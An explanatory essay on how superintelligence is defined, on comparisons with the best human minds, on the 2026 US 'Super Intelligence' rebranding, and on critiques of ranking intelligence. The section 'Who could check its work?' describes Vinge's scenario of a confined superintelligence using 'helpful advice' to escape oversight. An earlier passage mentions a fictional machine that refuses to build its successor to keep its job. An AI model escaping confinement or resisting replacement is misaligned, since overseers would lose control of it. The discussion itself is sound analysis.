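# Superintelligence as a concept: the comparison with humanity's best minds and what it assumes

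## What does "superintelligence" mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of interest. Most people who write about it have a machine in mind, usually called artificial superintelligence (ASI), but the term is broader. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) allowed for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

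Philosophers, AI companies, campaigners and legislators all use the word "superintelligence", but not always with the same meaning. The careful definitions all compare the machine with people, and none defines superintelligence by how the machine works internally.

### Six definitions

The oldest definition still in regular use comes from a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in order to argue that it would design even better machines. Bostrom defined "superintelligence" in a 1998 paper and worded the definition differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and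 the public supports it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had argued for a halt a month earlier in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The latest of the six definitions is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind that maps the routes by which AI might reach superintelligence.

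| Source | Wording | Yardstick | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" | any one person | all intellectual activities | "far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" | the best individual brains | practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills | "much" |
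| Bostrom, 2014 | an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" | humans, without saying which | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | "significantly" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | (in paraphrase) a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction or of steering events, where there is room to do much better | any one person | almost every such problem | "much" |
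| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | a system that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks" | large, well-coordinated groups of experts | virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster |

Every author here has had to decide whom to compare the machine with (the yardstick), on how many kinds of task (the breadth), and by how much the machine must outperform them (the margin).

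The definitions differ most in whom they compare the machine with. Good compares it with any single person, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. Bostrom's 1998 definition compares it with the best human brains. His 2014 sentence drops the word "best", so it could be read as referring to ordinary people, but elsewhere in the book he makes clear that he means the best current minds. The Statement's "all humans" could mean each person individually or everybody working together, which would be a far harder test.

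In 1998, Bostrom explicitly limited the term "superintelligence" to individual intellects. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but he did not count them as superintelligences because, he wrote, they are not intellects and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Others have set a higher threshold. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, considered systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

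Genewein and colleagues give a definition that falls between these two and is unusually concrete. They ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform such a group on virtually any problem, and in less time. They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve. If the group could use whatever technology it could get, the standard would keep rising, and in the extreme case the group could pass any test by building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

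These differences can change whether a given machine counts as superintelligent. A system could be well ahead of every individual at every kind of mental work but still slower and less inventive than the whole field of molecular biology. Good would have called it ultraintelligent, but it falls short of the DeepMind definition. Genewein and colleagues also grant that a system that only matches human experts, but does so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. No human is an expert in everything, so such a system would have a wider range of expertise than any person.

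The definitions are closer together on breadth, which they limit mainly with the hedges "practically", "virtually", "essentially" and "almost". The hedges are necessary because a child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine can far surpass perfect play. On a strict reading of Good's "all", there could therefore never be an ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly leave out problems on which there is little room to improve. Bostrom's list of examples includes wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity, which excludes a machine that is brilliant at mathematics and hopeless with people.

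The margin is the vaguest part of these definitions. They use "far", "much", "greatly" and "significantly", but none gives a unit of measurement. The nearest thing to a number in the table is DeepMind's factor of ten, which refers to speed, so the reader has to guess how much better the work itself should be.

### AGI, superhuman skill in one field, and ability profiles

Most discussions treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a milestone before superintelligence. An AGI is an AI system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. This definition also depends on which human is meant, and Genewein and colleagues use the median person.

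They borrow that threshold from an earlier Google DeepMind scheme by Morris and colleagues, who proposed five levels of performance. A system is "Emerging" if it does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. It is "Competent" from the 50th percentile of skilled adults upwards, "Expert" from the 90th, "Virtuoso" from the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Because the comparison is with skilled adults, "Competent AGI" is harder to reach than the phrase "median human" suggests. The median adult cannot translate a contract from Japanese at all, whereas the median person who has that skill is a respectable professional. The "Superhuman" level is close to superintelligence as Bostrom first defined it, but it doesn't require a system to outperform everyone by any particular margin.

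Morris and colleagues also apply the levels separately to narrow and general systems, which avoids the common mistake of confusing superhuman skill in one field with superintelligence. Machines have had such skill for decades. Chess programs beat every human player, AlphaGo defeated champions at the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences better than any person could. Among narrow systems, Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish at the top level and AlphaGo one level down, at "Virtuoso". Each of these systems works in only one field, so none is a superintelligence under any definition in the table, and Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaGo and AlphaFold by name.

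Many possible machines fall between the chess program and the all-round superintelligence. We can describe them with an ability profile, which lists a mind's scores on many different tasks without averaging them. Suppose the best human on a small test battery scores 90 out of 100 in mathematics, 80 in negotiation and 70 in engineering design. A machine that scores 99, 95 and 85 is ahead on every task. One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. When one mind dominates another, we can rank them without deciding which task matters most.

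A second machine scores 100, 60 and 98, an uneven profile that people in the field often call "jagged". To say whether this machine is smarter than the human, one has to weight the scores and combine them into a single number, called an index. With equal weights, the machine gets 86 and the human 80. If negotiation counts three times as much as each of the other tasks, the machine drops to 75.6 while the human stays at 80, so a different opinion about the importance of negotiation reverses the ranking without any change in the scores.

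Real AI systems seem to have uneven capabilities. Genewein and colleagues expect capability profiles to be jagged relative to human ones. They also observe that because current models are already superhuman in many respects, the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start. A system with an uneven profile can be narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence at once, depending on the task, although popular explainers often present these as successive stages.

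### Looser uses of the word

Companies have adapted the word to their own purposes. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would pursue "personal superintelligence", by which he meant an assistant that knows its users well and helps them reach their own goals. This describes a product and who controls it, but sets no threshold of ability that the assistant would have to pass. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, used "humanist superintelligence" to mean very advanced AI that stays under human control and serves people, with a preference for systems aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. Such a system could be superhuman in its own field and still lack the breadth that every definition in the table requires.

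The US government uses the term most broadly. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his government would start to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", as reported in Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order issued a week later, tells federal agencies to use the new term in their letters, websites and reports. The order's third section, reprinted with the rest of the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" exactly the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that meaning as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for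 objectives that humans have set. A program that recommends films fits that description, which sets no standard of comparison and no margin by which a system must exceed one.

The purpose was to improve the technology's public image, but people who study AI were not impressed. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, says the term exaggerates what current AI can do, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls it "just marketing".

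A proper official definition may still come. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose one for Congress to enact. None had appeared publicly by early December, but the adviser may have met the deadline without publishing the proposal. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute. Even if a definition is published, it may be of little use for this subject. It is supposed to reflect the capabilities in the order's preamble, which is about amplifying human ingenuity in science and medicine and sets no level of human performance that a system must exceed.

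The label has spread. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that neither the White House nor the regulator gave details, and that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process.

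Some members of Congress, meanwhile, want to outlaw superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a federal review system is running. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both bills were still in committee in November 2026. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold based on the computation used in training rather than on a comparison with people. Because another part of the US government uses "super intelligence" for film recommendations, while these members of Congress want prison terms of up to 20 years for breaking a law against it, readers of American documents from this period have to check which sense the writer intends.

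Coverage of the renaming also included doubtful claims about who coined "superintelligence". Business Today credits the mathematician John von Neumann in the early 1950s. Kommersant's *Трамп потребовал сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным к использованию*, a Russian newspaper report, credits the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1955. They cannot both be right, and neither gives a source. The McCarthy claim looks like a mix-up with "artificial intelligence", a term he did coin. Von Neumann's famous remark uses a different word. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes a colleague's paraphrase of a conversation in which von Neumann said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thinks he meant normal progress, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann came closer to the idea when he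 asked whether an automaton could build another more complicated than itself, but the word he used was "complication". Unless somebody produces a document showing that he coined "superintelligence", the claim is not worth repeating.

### What the comparison takes for granted

Serious definitions of superintelligence use phrases such as "much smarter than the best human brains", which sound simple. People reason from these phrases as if they were simple, and in doing so rely on assumptions about minds that could turn out to be false.

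One assumption is that minds can be ranked on a single scale, so that there is a definite answer to which of two minds is smarter even when each is better at some things, as in the example above. Another is that abilities go together: whatever makes a machine excellent at mathematics will tend to make it excellent at persuasion and planning as well. An author can define a superintelligence as good at everything without assuming this, but expecting someone to build one, rather than a collection of machines that each excel at a few things, does require it.

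Many writers also assume that the range of human intelligence is narrow, with the village idiot and the Nobel laureate close together on the scale, and they infer that a machine that reaches the first will soon pass the second. They further assume that there is much *headroom*, the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. A machine cannot "far surpass" people at tasks where they are already near the limit, such as noughts and crosses, and it is an open question how many important tasks are like that.

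The last assumption is that a superintelligence should be compared with individual people. Designing the jet airliner and sequencing the human genome each took many people working together. If what matters about a superintelligence is what it could do to people or for them, then the better comparison is with laboratories, companies and states. A machine could be far more capable than any individual and still be less capable than these groups.

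## Why is it compared with humanity's best minds?

Good compared his machine with the cleverest people to show that it could replace them as designers of better machines. Later writers kept the comparison, partly for other reasons. Critics object to it because people have often ranked minds to justify ruling over those ranked lowest.

### Good's argument

Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needs only two sentences for the argument, which has four steps:

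1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it could design even better machines, which leads to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth depends on something Good did not spell out. People built the ultraintelligent machine, and presumably it was the best they could build. If it is a better designer than they are, and better designers build better machines, then it can build a machine better than itself.

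Good had to compare the machine with the best designers because only a machine that outdoes them can design something they could not. The average person cannot design a computer at all, so a machine could be much better at it than the average person and still be useless. A machine that designs as well as a competent engineer would be useful, especially in large numbers, but the engineers who built it could already do work of that quality.

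The argument requires only that the machine be the world's best designer of machines, even if it is bad at other things, such as poetry and law. Good's definition includes skill at machine design because his machine surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities. His conclusion also depends on this breadth, since a runaway improvement in machine design would leave people far behind in other fields only if the new machines were better in those fields too. Some later versions of the argument avoid this assumption by dropping any general measure of intelligence.

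Good had reasons to expect a machine with broad abilities. He thought it would have to handle ordinary language well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also thought that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. If so, "designing machines" includes a good deal of psychology and neuroscience.

A machine that designs better than the best people would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion, though. Suppose, for illustration, that we could score design skill, that the best people score 100, and that they build a machine that scores 120. If every machine can build a successor 20 per cent better than itself, the fourth machine scores 207 and the growth continues. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the scores are 120, 130, 135 and so on, and never reach 140. Good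 wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises allow both outcomes.

Good was more worried about whether the machine would cooperate. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this problem could be overcome, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

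His comparison with a single person is also open to question, because engineers seldom design advanced machines alone. Bostrom noted in 1998 that producing a new chip took about 400 engineers.

### What the machine would be worth

Good also needed a reason for anyone to pay for such a machine. On British television in August 1962, B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

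He gave no calculation to support the doubling. The doubling implies that the distance from ordinary ability to genius and beyond is short, as later writers also assume when they put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on the scale of intelligence. Bowden's objection has also lost most of its force for a reason unrelated to genius. Once a program exists, copying it costs very little, whereas every human brain takes about twenty years to raise and educate.

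Good valued the ultraintelligent machine in units of the economist John Maynard Keynes, citing an estimate that Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, and Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", about £100 million, to build it.

The comparison with Keynes supports Good's estimate less than it seems to. Good justified the factor of a million by saying that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, which is a separate claim from its being a better economist. His article opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also admitted that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant. And much of Keynes's value came from governments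 listening to him, an influence that a machine with better economic ideas would not automatically have.

### From Good to Bostrom

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and said that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Whereas Good had compared the machine with the best people at a particular job, Vinge likened the gap between the machine and people to the gap between people and animals, and if the gap is that wide, it hardly matters whether the person is a genius.

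Vinge also distinguished two ways of surpassing people. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in kind, which he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. The distinction matters for the comparison with the best minds because an ordinary intellect running a million times faster would beat any expert at work that mainly takes time, but might never have an idea that a brilliant person has in an afternoon. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

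Like Good, he expected the step from human-level to superhuman intelligence to be short. He wrote that if people can build a machine equivalent to a human, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Five years later, Bostrom returned to comparing the machine with individuals. His "best human brains" sets the same standard as Good's "any man however clever", since whatever surpasses the best surpasses everyone. But his definition also lists wisdom and social skills, which have little to do with designing chips. It therefore described a mind that would be formidable in any situation, not just one that could start Good's intelligence explosion.

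Bostrom's forecast of when the hardware would be ready, however, is based on the human brain in general. He estimated its computing power by multiplying about 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gives roughly 10^17 operations per second. A second estimate, scaled up from the human retina, came to 10^14. A genius's brain would give much the same results, so the forecast is about when computers might match a typical person's hardware, and a separate argument is needed for how they would go on to surpass the best people.

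### Who could check its work?

The comparison with the best minds also marks the point at which people's ability to supervise a system changes. If a system is better than most lawyers but worse than the best, a firm can ask one of the best to check its work. Once it is better than all of them, no lawyer can catch its mistakes just by knowing more law.

Good noticed a version of this problem when he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then have to judge whether the machine's method was sound, although the machine is by definition much better than they are at such problems.

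Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines, examining their output and using it safely. Vinge replied that confinement was impractical. He described a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one of their days is about 2,700 years for the prisoner. The prisoner would surely, over time, think of "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

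This is a good argument, but it depends on speed rather than brilliance. Vinge's prisoner is an ordinary person with a lot of time. If a machine writes in a second what its supervisor needs a day to read, the supervisor will lose track of the details even if they are cleverer than the machine. People can therefore lose effective oversight of a machine before it surpasses the best human minds.

They may also keep some oversight afterwards, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A person who could never work out a safe's combination can easily test one they are given. Checking helps less with something such as a plan for an economy, where the results take years to appear and a bad result may be impossible to undo.

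People can use other machines to help them check a machine's work. Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working closely together, with the machine contributing speed and accuracy and the person contributing imagination. Vinge claimed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. A machine that beats the best person working alone may not beat the best person working with other machines, and the usual definitions of superintelligence don't specify how much help the person is allowed.

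### Famous names

The comparison is also used because it makes an abstract idea vivid. Almost everyone has some idea of what an Einstein or a Keynes can do, while "better than the 99.99th percentile on most cognitive tasks" gives the reader nothing to picture. Von Neumann is often used as the example. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan illustrates the hopes of people who want to enhance human abilities with mathematical skill to rival von Neumann's.

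A comparison with animals is less helpful for imagining a superintelligence. Hal Finney opened an online debate about Vinge's ideas by asking about the analogy that such a being would be to a human as a human is to an insect (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He found the analogy attractive, but pointed out that it suggests we could no more understand the being than an insect could understand human society. With a famous scientist, readers can at least start from known achievements and imagine more of them.

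Comparing a machine to a famous person misleads readers into attributing the person's other traits to it. Einstein had ambitions, a reputation and one body, and he was not equally good at everything. We can't infer from this what a machine would want or whether it would have the same combination of abilities.

### The history of ranking minds

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave looks at what people have used the idea of intelligence for. He begins with Aristotle, who held that those with more reason should rule and that a person who lacks it is "a slave by nature". For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power mainly by inheritance or God's will. Cave argues that mental ability became important again from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and colonial powers wanted to justify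 conquest.

The modern attempt to measure differences between minds began with the English scientist Francis Galton, who published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869. He wanted to show that mental ability is inherited and determines success in life. Part of his evidence came from the Cambridge mathematics examination, in which the top candidate one year scored 7,634 marks and the lowest candidate to gain honours scored 237. Galton concluded that the best candidates had more than thirty times the ability of the worst. This does not follow from the marks, because adding a few easy questions would change the ratio without changing anybody's ability. Galton's estimates of how widely people differ also depended on assuming that intelligence follows a bell curve. Pearson points this out in *Life of Francis Galton*, though he considered the assumption roughly right.

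Galton also invented the word "eugenics" for a programme to breed better human beings. He believed that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior, and that society should discourage them from having children.

The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first test resembling a modern IQ test in 1905. He wanted to find children who needed special education, and did not intend the test for fine rankings. In the United States, psychologists in the eugenics movement adapted it to rank everybody. Lewis Terman published a revised version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences". During the First World War the US Army tested 1.75 million recruits, and Carl Brigham used the results to rank races, with northern Europeans at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. His 1923 book contributed to much stricter immigration laws,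 which were already in force when he admitted that his analysis was baseless.

Cave suggests that this history still affects the debate about AI, including the fear of superintelligence. If people have absorbed the idea that the cleverest are entitled to rule, they will expect cleverer machines to become their masters. He adds that this might explain why so many of the people who worry most are affluent white men, who have long owed their position to a claim of superior intelligence and so have the most to lose. This is a hypothesis, and Cave offers no survey of what different groups fear.

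In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that the values behind the race to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that that movement's racism, classism and ableism remain widespread among the people involved in the race. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks with testable safety protocols instead of trying to build a machine that can do everything.

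Brennan grants that the label describes assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share, but objects that Torres treats these movements as a single ideology. Someone can take the danger from advanced AI seriously without wanting to enhance human beings or settle space. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whatever they think of transhumanism.

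### Is a person a set of tasks?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a complaint that doesn't depend on Galton. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio's website defined superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked him how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

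Vallor objects that Bengio's definition treats a person as a versatile machine for completing tasks, though she is willing to suppose that the brain is some kind of computer. She argues that "superhuman" means human but more so, like Superman, who loves and grieves as well as flying. Nobody calls an aeroplane superhuman because it travels faster than a runner. She thinks that if we use the word for a machine that feels nothing, we will gradually come to value people only for their output.

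This is a reasonable objection to the word "superhuman", but it has less force against "superintelligence". Bostrom's definition does not require consciousness, so a machine could meet it without having everything that matters in a person. The warnings about danger do not depend on the machine having all of that either. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. Vallor herself agrees with Bengio that powerful AI systems urgently need better governance.

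Her question about what counts as a task is harder to answer. Playing with your child is an intelligent activity, but no score would show that a machine had surpassed you at it. The definitions of superintelligence can cover only activities where we can say what doing better means. These include mathematics and engineering, but it is much less clear that they include the "general wisdom" on Bostrom's list.

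### What remains of the criticism

The standard reply to the historical criticism is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Galton also introduced the statistical technique of regression, which researchers of every political opinion use today. Cave concedes that the history does not discredit all intelligence testing, and he does not want people to stop using the word "intelligence". In *AI vs IQ*, he recalls that he used to doubt the singularity largely because of the quasi-religious awe surrounding it, which shows how an idea's associations can affect one's judgement of it.

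The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer all of the criticism. If a long tradition taught people to rank minds on a ladder, then the fact that the ladder seems obvious is poor evidence that it exists, and anyone who relies on it should have other evidence.

Cave is also right to separate intelligence from power. A machine that is better than everyone at mathematics does not rule anyone as a result, and a writer who predicts that it will must explain how. Vinge tries to explain this with his story of the prisoner, though his remark about rabbits and chimpanzees is only an analogy.

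Finally, the choice of which abilities to count is a value judgement. Cave quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who says that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, social adroitness or leadership. Bostrom's definition includes three of these or close equivalents, so his superintelligence would need more than a very high IQ, and findings about IQ may not apply to it. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists "Presuming Value-Neutrality" among six traps in discussions of AGI. Anyone who calls one mind smarter than another without saying at what risks the same mistake.

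The standard reply does not answer a later criticism from Vallor. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), on the physics blog 4gravitons, reproduces a post in which she says that general intelligence is an outdated scientific concept that refers to nothing real, like phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off. The blogger sympathises with much of this but thinks she is missing something important. If she is right, "much smarter than the best human brains" has no definite meaning, regardless of why people first ranked minds.

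## Does the idea need intelligence to be a single scale?

Before Vallor called the comparison meaningless, Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He is right that minds differ in many ways, but the usual definitions of superintelligence don't require a single scale. Only some of the claims that people attach to those definitions require one.

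### Kelly's objection

Kelly objects to charts like Bostrom's, which run from a small animal to a genius as though intelligence were a single quantity that could keep increasing. He names eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says nobody has evidence for a correct way to order them. By his account, squirrels remember for years where they buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly prefers to picture each mind as a point in a space with many dimensions, and he expects AI to produce minds that are different from ours but not "above" them.

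He also predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He notes that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

This prediction conflicts with Kelly's claim about meaning. To predict that no machine will ever do everything we do, but better, he has to understand what such a machine would be, and that description is very nearly the definition of superintelligence.

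He makes this prediction because engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind like a Swiss army knife would do many things passably and none as well as a specialist. That trade-off holds when resources are fixed. But a modern phone does sums much faster than a pocket calculator from 1975, and takes photographs as well, because it has vastly more transistors. The trade-off is a reason to expect a general machine to lose to specialised machines of the same size and date, but it doesn't imply that the general machine will lose to people.

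*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers the related view that for every activity where machines beat people, there is another where people beat machines, so neither is ahead overall. The paper argues that this view gets harder to defend as machines win in more fields. That is true, although the list of human advantages could shrink for a long time without ever becoming empty.

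### Better at everything, or better overall?

People say at least three different things about superintelligence, and each needs a different kind of measurement:

- It is *better than people at virtually everything*. This needs only dominance, which we can check one task at a time.
- It is *more intelligent overall*. This needs an index whenever the machine wins at some tasks and loses at others.
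- It is *a thousand times smarter*, or *as far above us as we are above mice*. This needs a scale on which ratios or distances mean something.

Kelly's objection does not apply to the claim that a machine could surpass people at virtually everything. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why using baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, and hitting with accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the position than the blogger because he is far better at each of those skills. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, arguing that a machine that exceeded people in all relevant dimensions would be smarter even by Kelly's strict standard.

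*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) mocked this type of argument three weeks before Kelly's essay came out. The April Fools' paper supposedly proves that no machine can be larger than a human. It argues that largeness might mean height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, so any future machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others, even though a container ship is larger than a human on all of them.

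The parody is effective against the claim that the words have no meaning. It does much less to show that a superintelligence is possible, since we have built ships and know how to weigh them. A commenter on the Princeton post raised a similar objection to the baseball example, saying that we pretty much know which skills make up centre fielding and asking whether we understand intelligence as well.

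The following invented scores show how dominance and an index can disagree. Higher is better, and the scores have no upper limit.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Plain average | Average with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human on each task | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 69 | 8.64 |
| System X | 99 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 88.5 | 83.4 | 9.39 |
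| System Y | 140 | 120 | 65 | 30 | 88.75 | 64 | 9.08 |

System X dominates the humans. System Y does not, because the best people beat it on tasks 3 and 4. Yet Y has a slightly higher unweighted average than X, so anyone who judged by that average would call Y more intelligent. X overtakes Y once tasks 3 and 4 each count 2 per cent more than tasks 1 and 2 each do, and the humans overtake Y once those tasks count about 2.6 times as much.

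Taking square roots changes the scores but keeps their order on every task, and it puts X's average back above Y's. Whether this is fair depends on the kind of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, describe the three usual kinds. An *ordinal* scale gives only the order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. An *interval* scale, such as Celsius, also lets us compare differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as the step from 20 to 30, although 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A *ratio* scale, such as mass or length, also has a true zero, so we can say that one object is twice as heavy as another. If the task scores are only ordinal, the square roots are as good as the originals, and there is no fact about whether X or Y has the higher average.

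X stays ahead of the humans whatever positive weights we choose and whatever order-preserving change we make to the scores, even if the change differs from task to task.

Getting from "better at every task" to "better overall" takes a further principle, which philosophers call Strong Pareto: one thing is better overall than another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all the others. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend it against the philosopher Ruth Chang, among others. They discuss her example of a life that might become worse when pleasure is added and nothing else changes, because the life becomes unbalanced. That may be a problem for theories of the good life, but it is hard to see how it could apply to task scores. If an enormous memory distracted a mind from its other work, its scores on that work would fall, and it would no longer be at least as good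 at every task.

Dominance often fails to give an answer. In *Value Driven Multidimensional Welfare Analysis*, Argyris (2023) notes that when dominance is used to compare the welfare of populations, its verdicts don't depend on any formula but are often few. Answers become rarer as the list of tasks grows. Suppose two minds are evenly matched and their results on different tasks are independent, so that each result is like a coin toss. The chance that a particular one of them wins all four tasks is 1 in 16, and with twenty tasks it is about one in a million. Dominance is much more common if abilities go together, as the general factor in test scores suggests they do in people.

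### When neither mind dominates

We often call one mind smarter than another even when it isn't better at everything. Russell's example is the chimpanzee, which probably has better short-term memory than a person, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would therefore be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Russell remarks that this is little comfort to the chimpanzees, who survive only because we allow it. He does accept that some comparisons are meaningless, such as whether AlphaGo is more intelligent than the Google search engine.

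D'Ambrosio and Hedden's *Multidimensional Adjectives* gives an account of words like "healthier" that fits both of Russell's cases. Suppose Bill has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, and Suzy's muscles and joints are somewhat worse than his. She is less healthy than Bill if her heart is also worse, and healthier if her heart is very much better. Somewhere in between, the answer becomes unclear because there are several acceptable ways to weigh hearts against joints. So "healthier" is vague but not meaningless. In the same way, "smarter" has a clear answer when every reasonable weighting agrees, as presumably happens with people and chimpanzees. Whether Y is smarter than the humans in the table is unclear until someone can say whether the last two tasks deserve 2.6 times the weight of the others.

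Counting which mind wins more tasks avoids the need for weights, but it can fail to identify a smartest mind. Suppose three machines rank A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so none is the smartest.

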